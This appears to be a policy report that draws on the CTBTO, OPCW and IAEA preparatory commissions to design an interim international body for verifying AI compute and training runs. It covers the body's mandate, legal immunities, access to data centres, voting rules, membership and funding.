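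The harder case began on 6 February 2026, when Thomas DiNanno, a US under secretary of state, accused China of conducting a nuclear test on 22 June 2020. *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* (Liang, 2026) calls this the first direct US accusation that China had violated its obligations as a signatory. DiNanno alleged that China had hidden its testing by "decoupling", setting off the explosion in a large underground cavity to weaken the seismic signal. China called the charge groundless and a pretext for the United States to resume its own tests.

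In his first statement, issued the same day, Floyd said that the system had picked up nothing on that date "consistent with the characteristics of a nuclear weapon test explosion", and that later analysis had not changed this. He added that the system could detect explosions of about 500 tonnes or more. Five days later, according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2026), China's ambassador in Vienna cited the statement in rejecting the US accusation.

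On 17 February another US official, Christopher Yeaw, said that the event had a magnitude of 2.75 and had come from Lop Nur, China's main nuclear test site. WBHM's *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test* quotes Yeaw as seeing "very little possibility that it is anything other than an explosion". In a second statement that day, Floyd (2026) said the system had detected two very small seismic events, 12 seconds apart, at 09:18 UTC on the date in question. Both were far below the 500-tonne level, and Floyd said these data alone were not enough to assess their cause with confidence. He added that the treaty's tools for settling disputed claims could be used only once it was in force.

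NORSAR, a Norwegian seismology foundation, could neither confirm nor refute the allegation. It found that the signal had strong compressional waves compared with its shear waves, which can indicate an explosion. But small earthquakes can produce the same pattern, especially when only one good station records them. Osugi reports that the station was in Kazakhstan and that NORSAR put the size of the events at 3 to 15 tonnes. CSIS's *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China's Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur* found nothing conclusive in satellite images.

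Decoupling makes the yield still more uncertain. In rock, it can shrink the apparent yield by a factor of 20 to 40, so an event that looks like 10 tonnes could be an explosion of 200 to 400 tonnes. *China's Secret Nuclear Tests* (2026), from the German research institute SWP, finds the evidence inconclusive but takes the suspicion seriously. It suggests the second signal could have come from the cavity collapsing after the blast. The coordinates in Floyd's statement fit this poorly, since they place the two events nearly 60 kilometres apart, and Osugi puts them more than 100 kilometres from the test site. But a single distant station may not locate such weak signals accurately. Kitov (2026), in *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020*, lists three possibilities: a test too small for the network, a test the data centre missed, or no test at all.

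Floyd's second statement is the better model for an AI body. It gave the measurements, the system's detection limit and the reason for not naming a cause. The first statement also gave the limit, but its main sentence sounded like a finding that no test had taken place, and China used it that way. If the data were too weak to identify the cause, they could not rule out a small explosion either. Osugi notes that nobody has explained why the two events appeared only in the second statement, and speculates that the US government and the secretariat had been in contact. Reporting both events on the first day would have left less room for such suspicions.

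Floyd also used the first statement to argue for bringing the treaty into force, calling the need "more urgent now than ever". The 1996 mandate requires the commission only to follow ratifications and advise signatories that request help, so his appeal was arguably a small case of mission creep. The appeal also gives a government that opposes the treaty an excuse to dismiss the data as advocacy.

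An inspection might have answered more. Chalmers and Wingo think inspectors would very likely find evidence of a nuclear explosion larger than about 100 tonnes, although the United States made this accusation more than five years after the event. The Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026) proposes voluntary confidence-building measures at former test sites in the meantime. According to SWP, the Biden administration had invited the other four recognized nuclear powers to send observers to the US site in Nevada, but China and Russia declined.

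### Tsunami warnings and other civil uses

The sensors used to detect nuclear tests also pick up earthquakes and ocean sounds. After the Indian Ocean tsunami of December 2004, the CTBTO commission began supplying data to tsunami warning centres. The background note to Floyd's statement mentions this use, along with earthquake monitoring and research on whale migration, climate change and monsoon rains.

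On a strict reading, this is mission creep, because the 1996 task lists do not mention tsunamis, whales or the climate. Warning centres need data quickly and at all hours, and supplying it can take staff and money away from preparing for the treaty. A service that may save lives is also hard to shut down, which gives a temporary body another reason to become permanent.

Defenders can point out that the founders left room for additions. They introduced most of the task lists with "inter alia" ("among other things") and called the appendix illustrative. The new uses rely largely on data that the stations already collect, and they give governments something useful every year while nine ratifications are still missing. This has plausibly helped maintain political support, but no one can say how many governments would have lost interest without it.

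Tsunami warning seems a reasonable addition, because it requires no judgement about any government's conduct and exposes few secrets. Civil uses of AI monitoring would need more care, because records of chip use could reveal that a company is about to finish a new model, and export-control officials might want them as evidence. An interim body could probably share regional totals with electricity planners without much harm, but operators would have good reason to leave the pilot if it passed site records to law enforcement.

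### A model mandate

The proposed mandate below is for an interim AI body that operates without a treaty. It draws on both task lists and on the trouble over Lop Nur.

| Task | Status | Condition or reason |
|---|---|---|
| Develop and test monitoring tools, evaluations and inspection equipment | Permitted | Each project must address a question on the members' list |
| Train staff; draft manuals and model agreements | Permitted | Drafts needed for the next pilot come first |
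| Report measurements, error margins and detection limits to members | Permitted | All members get the same report |
| Run a pilot monitor | Conditional | Written consent from the host state and the operator |
| Visit a site to explain an unusual signal | Conditional | Invitation from the host state |
| Advise treaty negotiators | Conditional | On request, with the advice open to all members |
| Share data for civil uses | Conditional | Members' approval, the operator's consent and no new data collection |
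| Comment publicly on a disputed event | Conditional | Measurements and their limits only |
| Declare that a state or company broke a rule | Forbidden | Judgement belongs to states |
| Demand access to a site | Forbidden | No treaty in force provides the right |
| Campaign for a treaty or a particular limit | Forbidden | Undecided states must be able to trust the data |
| Give site data to police, tax or export-control agencies | Forbidden | Operators would stop volunteering |

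The mandate's list of tasks should be closed, with no "inter alia". To add a task, members should have to adopt a written decision that states the task's cost and end date. This would be slower than the test-ban approach, and staff might miss a useful opportunity while they wait. But AI tools have many more possible uses than seismometers, and a body with an open list could drift into general AI regulation within a few years. An early sign of this drift would be a budget line that matches no paragraph of the mandate.

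A more serious objection is that such a body would be powerless, because it could watch a company do something dangerous and be unable to say so. Members could reduce this risk by guaranteeing that all of them receive the facts by a fixed deadline, whether or not the host state agrees with them. Governments would then decide how to respond.

### A hard case: an unexplained run at a pilot site

Suppose an operator has volunteered a data centre with 100,000 AI chips and declared that the site only uses finished models to answer users' queries. A pilot monitor measures electricity use and traffic between the chips. For 60 days the chips run at a steady high load and exchange data in regular bursts, as they would in a large training run. At the speeds used in the earlier example, the site could have performed about 2 × 10²⁶ operations in that time, a fifth of the illustrative cap of 10²⁷.

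Like the signals near Lop Nur, the measurements fit more than one cause, and the explanation may be innocent. The operator might have rented the chips to climate scientists, run many small training jobs at once or forgotten to update its declaration. The monitor could also be faulty.

The treaty's 96-hour clarification procedure offers a workable timetable. In the first 24 hours, staff would secure a copy of the raw records, check the instruments and send a question to the host state and the operator. They would have to secure the records first, because the question would warn anyone who wanted to tamper with them. The host state would then have 48 hours to answer. In the last 24 hours, staff would send the measurements and any answer to every member at once. If the host state did not reply, staff would still send the report and note in it that no reply had come.

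Telling the host state first allows a training run to continue while officials exchange messages, whereas a nuclear test is over by the time a sensor records it. At this site, four more days of training would add about 1.4 percent of the cap, which members could probably tolerate. At a site ten times as powerful, they would add 14 percent, and members might want a shorter deadline. Telling every government immediately would be faster, but a false alarm could then expose a company's business.

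The report could state that the site ran at high load for 60 days, that this pattern was not in the operator's declaration and that staff could not determine the cause. It could also give 2 × 10²⁶ operations as an upper estimate, with the assumptions behind it. Staff could not call the activity an "illegal training run" or accuse the operator of cheating. They also could not say they had found "no evidence of a violation", because governments would read that as a finding of compliance. Even the word "undeclared" could mislead, since a volunteer may have had no duty to declare the work.

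Staff would say nothing in public at this stage. Members could question the host state themselves or press it to invite a visit, but the body could not require one. If a government made the matter public, staff would release the agreed facts within a day, including any weak or unexplained signals from the same period. They would use the same wording whether the site was in the United States, China or a smaller country.

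## Giving the body legal standing, immunities and access

Whoever runs a pilot like this one would have to sign a contract with the operator, own the monitor and keep the records out of reach of courts and police. An organization can do this in its own name only if it has legal personality, meaning that the law lets it hold rights and duties, as a company can. An interim AI body would also need immunities, which stop courts and officials from interfering with its work. Neither legal personality nor immunities would give it the right to enter the sites it monitors, so that right would have to come from a separate source.

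### How a resolution can create an organization

The CTBTO commission got its legal personality from the signatories' resolution of November 1996, which no state had to ratify. The resolution gave the commission "standing as an international organization, authority to negotiate and enter into agreements", and any other legal capacity its work required.

CTBTO's *National Implementation Measures* (2012), a note by the commission's executive secretary, explains why this was enough. The resolution recorded an agreement among the signatories and, unlike the treaty, did not depend on ratification, so it bound them as soon as they adopted it. A state that signs the treaty after that automatically becomes a member of the commission.

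This argument rests on the general rule that states can bind themselves in whatever form they agree on. The *Guide to Provisional Application of Treaties* (2021), by the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, says that states can agree to apply a treaty provisionally through an act they adopt at a conference. The guide covers treaties rather than new organizations, so it supports the preparatory commission's case only by analogy. The International Court of Justice went further in 1949, when it reasoned that the United Nations must have international legal personality because its members had given it tasks it could not otherwise perform. A new body does not have to rely on this kind of inference if an explicit clause grants it legal personality.

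Other institutions have treated the commission as a real organization. The United Nations publishes the commission's agreements with Russia and Senegal in its treaty series. An agreement with the UN, in force since 2000, lets the commission's staff travel on UN documents that list their privileges.

Legal standing is weakest at the national level, because a judge or customs officer may not recognize an organization that no national law mentions. Some governments doubted the legal effect of the 1996 resolution, but according to the executive secretary's note, later agreements with individual states avoided this problem. Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom also issued regulations or orders recognizing the commission, and Russia recognized it in the law ratifying the treaty. The founders of an AI body could ask each government, before it joins, whether it needs a similar measure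 and how long that would take.

### The headquarters agreement

The 1996 resolution required the host country to grant the commission the legal status and immunities it needed to work independently. Austria had offered to host the future organization more than two years before the commission existed, in the Conference on Disarmament's *Letter dated 4 August 1994 from the Permanent Representative of Austria*. By July 1996 negotiators had decided to put Austria's promises into a draft host agreement, according to the Conference on Disarmament's *Informe del Colaborador de la Presidencia sobre la situacion* (1996). But the final agreement did not take effect until 1 November 1997, more than seven months after the secretariat opened in Vienna.

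The Preparatory Commission for the Comprehensive Nuclear Test-Ban Treaty Organization can sign contracts, buy and sell property and bring lawsuits under its agreement with Austria. Nobody can sue it without its consent, and even a claimant who wins cannot seize its assets. Austrian officials may not enter its offices without the executive secretary's permission, which they can presume only in a fire or a life-threatening emergency. Its files are inviolable wherever they are. Austria may not intercept its official communications, and the commission may encrypt them. The agreement set the rent at one schilling a year.

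The commission can also import and export equipment free of Austrian duties and trade restrictions. An AI body would want the same freedom for its test hardware, but a host country can waive only its own rules. If the United States required an export licence for advanced chips, an agreement with Austria would not remove it.

Ordinary staff have immunity for what they say and do in their official work, and they keep it after they leave. The executive secretary has the status of an ambassador. Senior officials and members of national missions have the privileges of diplomats. The agreement also protects outside experts on authorized missions, including those who are unpaid or on loan from another employer.

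AI companies may reasonably worry about giving people with legal immunity access to their secrets. Ordinary staff immunity covers only official acts, so it should not protect an engineer who sold a developer's secrets. A senior official with diplomatic immunity would be harder to prosecute, because that immunity also covers most private acts. An AI body could reduce the problem by giving full diplomatic status only to its head and publishing the conditions under which it would waive immunity.

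Companies also need a way to claim compensation from a body they cannot sue. The agreement with Austria requires the commission to provide other means of settling contract disputes. If the commission insures itself against damage arising from the use of its offices, injured people can sue the insurer directly in Austrian courts. An AI body could offer operators binding arbitration, backed by insurance that covers data leaks. Without the insurance, an operator that won its case might be unable to collect compensation.

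The Netherlands hosted the OPCW commission, but a headquarters agreement mainly protects an organization in its host country. The executive secretary's note describes two ways to extend that protection to other countries. The UN, the IAEA and the International Criminal Court have general conventions that their members can join, while the permanent OPCW negotiates a separate agreement with each member state. The OPCW's method would suit an interim AI body better, because the body could start with the few states that offer pilot sites.

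### Facility agreements and what happens without them

The CTBTO commission also needs an agreement with each of the 89 states that host part of its monitoring network. CTBTO's *Facility Agreements* explains that the host state owns and operates a station but places it under the commission's authority. A facility agreement sets out how the state and the commission share the work. Almost all of these agreements apply the UN's 1946 convention on privileges and immunities to the commission's activities in the host state.

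CTBTO's *Background Document by the Provisional Technical Secretariat* (2025) reports that 50 of the 89 host states had signed agreements and that 42 agreements were in force. It dates these figures to 31 July 2023, which is probably a mistake, because the 2023 *Background Document* gave 49 and 41 for the same day. Indonesia signed in February 2025, which would account for the difference. In March 2026, Côte d'Ivoire became the 51st state to sign.

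The 38 states that have not signed an agreement include the United States, China, Japan and Germany. Even after signature, an agreement can take years to enter into force. Canada's took effect on the day it was signed, but Israel's took more than nine years. Sri Lanka signed in June 2000 and had still not brought its agreement into force in 2026, although the commission chose it in 2023 to host a large inspection exercise.

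Stations can operate without these agreements. By mid-2025 the commission had installed 94 percent of its stations, although the states with agreements in force host only about 55 percent of the network. In many places staff started work under an exchange of letters, some of which contained little more than permission to come and begin.

The CTBTO note of 2012 reported that customs had held up shipments of repair equipment for anything from several months to more than a year, and that stations lost data as a result. Some equipment was scrapped in the host country because national rules barred its export for repair or because exporting it would have cost more than it was worth. A facility agreement did not always prevent such problems, since customs officers might also need a national law before they could grant an exemption.

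CTBTO's *Update to National Implementation Measures* (2022) reports that the commission paid $6.75 million in taxes and duties between 1998 and 2021. Refund requests rarely succeeded, so all members were in effect paying taxes to a few of them. But the sum is less than 0.3 percent of the commission's budgets up to 2023, which total roughly $2.9 billion, and the delays probably did more harm.

Delays would be worse for an AI body. A seismometer would still be useful after a year in a customs warehouse, but a monitor designed for one generation of AI chips could be out of date when it arrives. Founders could test a host's commitment by sending one device through customs before they announce a pilot. If it is still at the border three months later, the host has not passed its promises on to the officials who must carry them out.

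### Four founding instruments for an AI body

States have at least four ways to found an interim AI body. The table shows what each would usually provide, though much depends on the exact text.

| Founding instrument | Legal personality | Immunity from suit | Protection of files |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resolution of the founding states | Yes, if the text grants it | Only through a host agreement and national laws | Only through a host agreement and national laws |
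| UN General Assembly resolution creating a UN body | Shares the UN's | The UN's, in states that have joined the 1946 convention | Strong, as UN archives |
| Memorandum between governments | Usually none | None for the body itself | Only the secrecy laws of the government holding the files |
| Office hosted by an existing organization | Shares the host organization's | The host organization's, where its agreements apply | The host organization's, where its agreements apply |

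A General Assembly resolution would give the strongest protection on the first day, but the new body would have to follow UN staffing and budget rules. A memorandum would be the easiest to write and the least useful, because one of the governments would have to sign every contract and hold every file. A rival government would be unlikely to send sensitive data to a body set up this way.

A hosted office could open quickly in a city where the host organization already has immunities, but it might need a new agreement anywhere else. For example, when the European Forest Institute, an existing international organization, decided to open an office in Britain, it negotiated the *UK European Forest Institute Host Country Agreement* (UK Government, 2024) to define its status and immunities there. The host organization's members would also have a say in the office's work, and they might include governments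 that want the office to fail.

If states begin with an expert group, a hosted office is probably enough while the experts are only meeting and writing. States should adopt a founding resolution, with a clause like the CTBTO commission's, before the body buys monitors or accepts company records. Since no AI treaty makes its signatories members of such a body, each government would have to join by a separate written declaration. Every early contract should allow the office to transfer its rights and duties to a successor, as the 1996 resolution provides for a transfer to the permanent test-ban organization.

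### Getting into a private data centre

None of the four instruments would give anyone the right to enter a private data centre. Immunities protect the body's own offices, files and people. An operator may turn inspectors away unless a national law or a contract requires it to admit them.

Some states passed laws of this kind for the test ban. Niue, a small Pacific island state, has an act covering search warrants for on-site inspections and the obstruction of international inspectors. Sweden and the United Kingdom passed inspection laws in 1998. But the commission cannot yet carry out inspections, so it has had no practice in using these laws to enter a site against its owner's wishes.

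The commission's model for facility agreements, CTBTO's *Draft Agreement/Arrangement* (2022), commits the host government only to "all reasonable efforts" to make local entities cooperate. This weak commitment can work for a seismic station that the state owns. It is harder to rely on at a data centre, where one company may own the building, another may own the chips and hundreds of customers may rent them. Some of these parties' contracts may forbid sharing any information about the work.

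A national law would give more secure access than a contract, but legislators may refuse to let foreign officials into private buildings before any treaty requires it. A pilot could therefore start with a contract, although the operator could refuse to renew it, or break it and pay damages, perhaps just when the monitor has found something odd. A government could make this less likely by requiring cooperation from companies that accept public subsidies or lease public land for their data centres.

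### Terms for a pilot site

For an AI pilot, the host government, the operator and the interim body should all sign the same agreement. The government would grant visas, immunities and customs clearance, and the operator would let the body into the building. The table compares terms from the test-ban model with proposed terms for AI.

| Subject | Test-ban model | Proposed AI pilot |
|---|---|---|
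| Activities | Listed in an appendix that both parties can change | The same, with the operator's consent |
| Visiting team | Host may refuse individuals; the commission may propose replacements | The same, with a limit on refusals and a record of them for members |
| Notice of a visit | Consultations at least 14 days before arrival | 14 days for installation; 48 hours for a visit to explain an unusual signal, once the host has issued an invitation |
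| Equipment checks | Host may inspect; the team leader may attend | Joint inspection, after which both sides seal the device |
| Ownership of installed equipment | Passes to the host government on arrival | Stays with the interim body |
| Immunities and taxes | UN convention applies; no direct taxes or customs duties | The same, confirmed in national law before equipment ships |
| Data | Each party gives the other its data and official reports | Host and operator receive the same measurements as the body |
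| Faults | Host reports the problem and the expected repair time | Operator reports within 24 hours; members learn of any gap in the data |
| Disputes | Consultation, then advice from the commission | Consultation, then binding arbitration |
| Duration | Until a new agreement with the permanent organization | Fixed term, with rules for removing equipment and returning data |

The proposal that the interim body keep ownership of the monitor departs furthest from the test-ban model, in which equipment passes to the host because host states own the stations. An operator that owned the monitor could open it, or keep it when the pilot ended. But customs officers may treat a monitor owned by the interim body as foreign property, so the customs exemption has to be in place before the device ships.

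At the site with 100,000 chips described earlier, a training run could add almost 5 percent of the illustrative cap during a 14-day notice period. That delay is acceptable for a visit to install a monitor but too long for one to find out what caused a signal.

Operators are likely to negotiate hardest over the confidentiality of their data. The test-ban model covers confidentiality in a single sentence that refers to the treaty and the commission's decisions. An AI body would at first have neither, so the agreement itself would have to contain the confidentiality rules. The body's immunity protects only its own copies of the records, so a court could still order the operator to hand over the operator's copies.

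## Deciding who belongs and how votes are taken

The members of an interim AI body would have to approve a pilot's confidentiality rules, budget and equipment, and any change to its mandate. The founders therefore need to decide which states are members and how many must agree before staff can act.

### Three ways to fill the seats

Every state that signed the chemical weapons or test-ban treaty received a seat on its commission, and existing members could not keep a signatory out. The OPCW Preparatory Commission ended with 162 members. Signing was a weak requirement, but it meant that every member had at least declared an intention to join the treaty.

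The IAEA's founders preferred a small preparatory commission. An annex to the IAEA Statute named 12 states, including the United States, the Soviet Union, Belgium, Portugal and South Africa. The conference that approved the Statute added Argentina, Egypt, Indonesia, Japan, Pakistan and Peru. The Preparatory Commission of the IAEA reported that 81 nations had approved the Statute, so most of them had no seat while the 18 members drafted the agency's first programme and budget. But the small group moved quickly, setting up a technical working group three days after the commission was formed.

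The high-seas biodiversity commission had the widest membership. The UN General Assembly opened it to all UN members, members of the UN's specialized agencies and parties to the law of the sea convention, so a state could help draft the rules without having signed the agreement. Certain organizations could attend as observers, according to the United Nations' *Participation*.

An AI body open to all UN members would have broad backing, but governments that only wanted to slow it down could also join. A fixed list of member states would be faster, but somebody would have to choose them, and the states left out would resent it. A compromise is to admit any state that accepts the mandate in writing and contributes something a trial needs, such as a site, equipment, data or an engineer on loan.

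### The test-ban rule and its one hard test

The CTBTO commission's founding resolution sets out how members take a decision:

1. Members look for consensus. In diplomatic practice this means that nobody formally objects, even if some dislike the result.
2. If a question still comes up for a vote, the chair postpones the vote for 24 hours, uses the time to seek a deal and reports back before it runs out.
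3. If there is still no deal, members vote. A simple majority decides questions of procedure, and questions of substance need two thirds.
4. If members dispute which kind of question it is, they treat it as one of substance unless two thirds of them decide otherwise.

The last step stops a narrow majority from pushing something through by calling it procedural. Both majorities count only members "present and voting", so a state that stays away does not affect the result.

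In practice, members rarely go beyond seeking consensus. Mayhew and Höfter write that all of the commission's policy-making organs aim for it. PassBlue's *Bickering at the Nuclear Test-Ban Organization Reflects Global Hardening* (2020) described an October 2020 vote as the first controversial decision by a two-thirds majority in 24 years.

Under the resolution, a state that has not paid its contribution in full within 365 days of receiving the bill loses its vote until it pays. The other members can make an exception if the cause was beyond the state's control. As the election of a new executive secretary approached and the pandemic strained many budgets, 29 states asked for an exception, according to *CTBTO Clears Path for Leadership Decision* (Kimball, 2020), though PassBlue counts 25. The members voted on three proposals about who could vote.

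| Proposal | For | Against | Abstained | Share of votes cast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| African Group: restore all 29 | 35 | 42 | 12 | 45% | Failed |
| Russia: restore 15, including Iran | 43 | 42 | 14 | 51% | Failed |
| Canada: restore 9 | 52 | 20 | 16 | 72% | Passed |

Canada's proposal passed in the third vote only because abstentions were not counted. If they had been, it would have had 59 percent, short of the required two-thirds. The two-thirds threshold also protected the United States, which strongly opposed Russia's list, apparently because Iran was on it. That list won a bare majority, with France and Germany in favour, but fell short of the threshold. Russia's ambassador called the outcome "politically motivated" but said it was time to move on to the election.

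The election took longer. In December 2020 Robert Floyd fell one vote short of two thirds against Lassina Zerbo, who was seeking a third term. Kimball (2021), in *States Finally Settle on Next Leader for CTBTO*, reports that Floyd won in May 2021, in a fifth round of balloting, with 96 votes. This was exactly two thirds, so 144 states must have voted. Floyd won more than 60 percent of the vote in every May ballot. A simple-majority rule would have ended the contest months earlier, but under strict consensus Zerbo's supporters could have blocked Floyd indefinitely.

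### Where decisions take shape

Smaller meetings usually settle most of a question before it reaches the full commission. For example, the secretariat drafts a budget every two years, and an Advisory Group on financial and administrative matters examines it first. States nominate the group's experts, who serve as individuals rather than as government representatives. Working Groups A and B then consider the draft and make recommendations to the commission, which decides.

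According to CTBTO's *Schedule of Sessions*, the full commission met in June 2025 and next met from 10 to 12 November. The Advisory Group began meeting on 22 September and Working Group A on 13 October, so the autumn round took about seven weeks. A wait of several months between decisions is tolerable for seismic stations that will run for decades, but an AI body testing monitors on hardware that may soon be out of date would need a technical group that can make decisions between sessions of the full body.

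An AI body could copy the Advisory Group with little change, because experts who do not represent a government are freer to say that a project wastes money. A similar panel could also check the statistics behind a proposed measurement method before diplomats discuss the method.

### Counting votes in a body of thirty

If the interim body has 30 members and all of them vote, a two-thirds majority requires 20 votes, so 11 states can block a decision. A simple majority requires 16 votes, so 15 states can block. Under consensus, any one state can block.

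A technical standard might set the largest error allowed when a monitor counts chips. If 19 states vote for it and 11 against, it fails by one vote. But if two of the opponents abstain, only 28 votes count, the threshold falls from 20 to 19, and the standard passes. A chair with 24 hours to find a solution may therefore need to persuade only two opponents to abstain.

If a budget passes by 20 votes to 10, but the 10 opponents include the states that were to pay most of the money, the body may never receive it. Requiring consensus makes this less likely, but it also lets one government block the work of the other 29. The body could limit the damage from a deadlock by continuing the previous year's budget until members agree on a new one.

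The release of a finding should not depend on a vote. If release required consensus, the state hosting the site could suppress the measurements by itself. Under a two-thirds rule it would need ten allies, which a large power could probably find. Under the 96-hour timetable proposed earlier, staff would send out the results without needing approval.

### What consensus has cost and bought

The final report of the OPCW commission shows that working only by consensus left several issues unresolved after four years. Members had not agreed on a clear understanding of what counts as a chemical weapon, or on how much notice to give of a challenge inspection, which one state can demand of another. They also had not settled how to distribute seats for the first election to the executive council, or how to treat plants that process castor beans, the source of the poison ricin.

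Feakes and Kenyon found that by 2000 member states had formally settled 12 of the 46 issues that the commission had added to its original list, while the secretariat or the executive council had settled another 10 in practice. The other 24 had no formal decision. On many questions the secretariat applied its own approach and governments accepted it without comment. A state that blocks a decision to keep control may therefore leave that decision to the staff.

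In Vienna, consensus has slowed work on the manual for on-site inspections. *Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty (CTBT)* (2009), a cable from the US Mission to the UN in Vienna, describes delegates editing the draft line by line when the commission was almost 13 years old. They debated whether to place seismic sensors 3 to 5 or 3 to 6 kilometres apart. Iran wanted the inspectors and the host state to agree before anyone marked a boundary. The United States objected that there might be no time for this, and the two sides settled on "consultation".

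One exchange suggests a way to shorten such arguments. Iran doubted that the sensors would be useful because it thought analysing their data took at least ten days. A member of the secretariat replied that in a field exercise the year before, the whole analysis had taken only four or five. According to the cable, which gives the American account, the chair still postponed the text to the next session, but delegates now had a measurement to argue about. An AI body could require a trial before any debate on a technical standard, so that objectors would have to explain what was wrong with the results.

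Political disputes have also affected routine business. In November 2025 the EU (2025) expressed "strong disappointment" at a recommendation to reappoint a director from Russia, and regretted that the Middle East and South Asia group had again nominated no vice-chair. It still promised to help bring the meeting to a successful end. Such objections let governments record their disapproval without stopping the work.

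At the same meeting, members adopted a budget with zero nominal growth for 2026 and 2027, meaning that it will not rise with inflation. The CTBTO (2026) attributes this to "the fiscal challenges of our times". The commission's budgets had traditionally kept pace with inflation, and the EU warned that the freeze would affect the upkeep of the monitoring stations. G77's *G 77 and China Statement for the 69th WG A* (2026) then called for the smallest possible price adjustment in 2027, because developing countries were already short of money. When every member must agree to a budget, it tends towards the amount that those least willing to pay will accept, although the public statements do not show who insisted on the freeze.

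Consensus can also hide who is responsible for a failure. The May 2026 conference to review the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty was the third in a row to end without agreement among the treaty's 191 parties. AP's *Conference at UN to review nuclear nonproliferation treaty fails to reach agreement* (2026) quotes the chair as saying that "no one blocked consensus", though a clause about Iran's nuclear programme was an important reason for the failure. A recorded vote would at least have shown how many governments opposed the text, and which ones.

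The benefits of consensus are harder to measure. The IAEA commission's unanimous report had American and Soviet support at the height of the Cold War. The United States, China, Russia and Iran all still belong to the test-ban commission. They might also have stayed if the commission had decided matters by vote, but a government that has never lost an important vote has one less reason to leave.

### Who should sit on an AI body

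The membership of the United States and China matters most, because other states would learn little about the most capable models from a monitor that neither country will test on its own chips. Making their membership a condition for starting would still be a mistake, since either could then block the body by refusing to join. Other states could start trials and hold seats open for the two countries. They could also agree that any standard adopted before the two joined would get one review afterwards.

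States without leading AI companies also have a claim to seats. Some host data centres or supply parts for chips, and all of them could be harmed by a dangerous model. On the IAEA's Board of Governors, ten seats go to the members most advanced in atomic technology, including the production of raw materials such as uranium. Any region without one of the ten gets a seat for its own most advanced member. The General Conference, in which every member state has one vote, elects 22 more, mostly by region. An AI verification body could assign its first group of seats by chip production and computing capacity, and reserve elected seats for other states.

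Leading posts can serve the same purpose. The OPCW commission agreed at its first session that if its executive secretary came from a developed country, the permanent organization's first head should come from a developing one. It then appointed a British executive secretary.

Taiwan's membership is a harder question than any the older commissions faced. TSMC makes most of the world's advanced chips there, but Taiwan is not a UN member and China claims it as part of its territory. China would probably refuse to join if Taiwan had a seat. Admitting TSMC as a corporate observer might give the body the technical knowledge it needs without raising the question of statehood.

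Other companies could be observers on similar terms. They know what a monitor would do to a working data centre, but they also have an interest in weak standards. They could speak and submit papers in the technical group, but they should have no vote, no access to another operator's data and no part in choosing suppliers. States should also have to name any company employees in their delegations, because the test-ban model lets each representative bring advisers. Admitting observers can cause disputes. IDDRI reports that negotiators of the high-seas rules have considered letting either one third or two thirds of the parties keep an observer out.

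Members that don't pay their dues should lose their vote, if only because there would otherwise be no sanction at all. Kenyon and Sims recalled that the OPCW commission had no legal means to act against states that didn't pay, and recommended the test-ban rule for a biological weapons body. The penalty is mild where members rarely vote, since a state loses its vote but keeps its seat. It becomes highly contentious just before an election, as in 2020, when only 123 of 184 signatories could vote even after the dispute. An AI body could have its independent financial experts judge requests for exceptions on a fixed date each year, well before any election.

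### Consensus on policy, majorities on technical work

The main argument for consensus is that the body can achieve little without the states that have the most advanced AI, and those states don't need the body. In a group of 30, the United States and China together would need nine allies to block a two-thirds vote. Either might refuse to join on those terms, or leave after losing an important vote.

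However, a consensus rule could let a single member halt technical work for unrelated reasons, and the members that would benefit most from delay may be those with the most to hide. IDDRI considers a move beyond consensus necessary to avoid paralysis in international cooperation, but notes that it remains a source of tension among states.

Under the mandate proposed earlier, the interim body's staff could install a monitor or visit a site only with the host's permission. A state that lost a vote on a technical standard could still refuse every device, so being outvoted would harm it much less than under a binding treaty. The founders could therefore divide decisions as follows.

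| Decision | Rule | Votes that block it, of 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Change the mandate, or set a spending ceiling for several years | Consensus | 1 |
| Approve a yearly budget under the ceiling | Two thirds, after a 24-hour delay | 11 |
| Adopt a test method or equipment standard | Two thirds, after a trial | 11 |
| Set meeting dates and agendas | Simple majority | 15 |
| Send measurements to members | No vote; fixed deadline | None |

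The line between policy and technical work is the weak point. A rule on how finely a monitor records electricity use looks technical, but finer records could reveal what a company is training. If any member could move such a question into the first row by calling it political, every decision would soon require consensus. The founders could list the technical subjects in advance and require 11 members to reclassify one. A state with a real security concern should be able to find ten others that share it or, failing that, refuse the device at its own sites.

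The compromise would be failing if members kept reclassifying test methods as policy, or if the technical group ran trials but never voted on the results. Staff would then have to choose the standards, as OPCW staff did, but without a treaty's authority.

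## Paying for the body

An interim AI body would have to pay staff, rent chips and run trials from its first months, before any permanent organization exists to take over its debts. The CTBTO commission's accounts are the best available guide to these costs. The main risk of relying on membership dues is that a large member may stop paying, a problem that both the CTBTO commission and the OPCW ran into in 2026.

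### What the test-ban commission costs

The commission's budget was US$139.31 million in 2025, and CTBTO's *The Organization* gives the same figure for 2026. Members set the budget in two currencies to reduce the effect of exchange-rate swings. According to CTBTO's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), they approved $81.5 million and €57.8 million for 2025, and the $139.31 million total counts each euro as one dollar. At the July 2025 exchange rate, the budget was worth about $149 million.

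If the zero-growth freeze lasts through 2027 and prices rise by 2.5 percent a year, the 2027 budget will buy about 5 percent less than the 2025 budget did. Members accepted the freeze by consensus despite "widely disparate views on the budget level", according to *Philippines Lauded for Its Leadership in Passing the Comprehensive Nuclear Test-Ban Treaty* (2025), a notice about the Philippine ambassador who chaired the talks.

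From 1997 to 2025, the commission had about $3.15 billion to spend. CTBTO's *Background Document by the Provisional Technical Secretariat of the Preparatory Commission* (2025) reports that about 80 percent of this went to verification, including $558 million, or 18 percent of the total, for building and upgrading stations. The rest of the verification money, more than 60 percent of the total, paid for work such as running the stations, analysing their data and preparing inspections. A founder who budgets mainly for equipment would therefore leave out most of the cost.

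### Where the money can come from

The CTBTO commission is funded mainly by assessed contributions, membership payments set by an agreed scale. Its founding resolution uses the UN scale, which is based largely on national income, and adjusts it because the commission and the UN have different members. The adjustment matters more in a small body. If 30 members together account for 80 percent of the UN scale, each member's share must rise by a quarter to cover the whole budget. A state that pays 4 percent at the UN would pay 5 percent, and the United States would go from 22 percent to 27.5 percent unless members agreed on a ceiling.

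Assessed contributions suit salaries and rent because they arrive every year and no donor chooses how the money is spent. They are slow to start because each government has to find the money in its own budget. If an AI body were founded without a treaty, each state's declaration of joining would also need to include a promise to pay.

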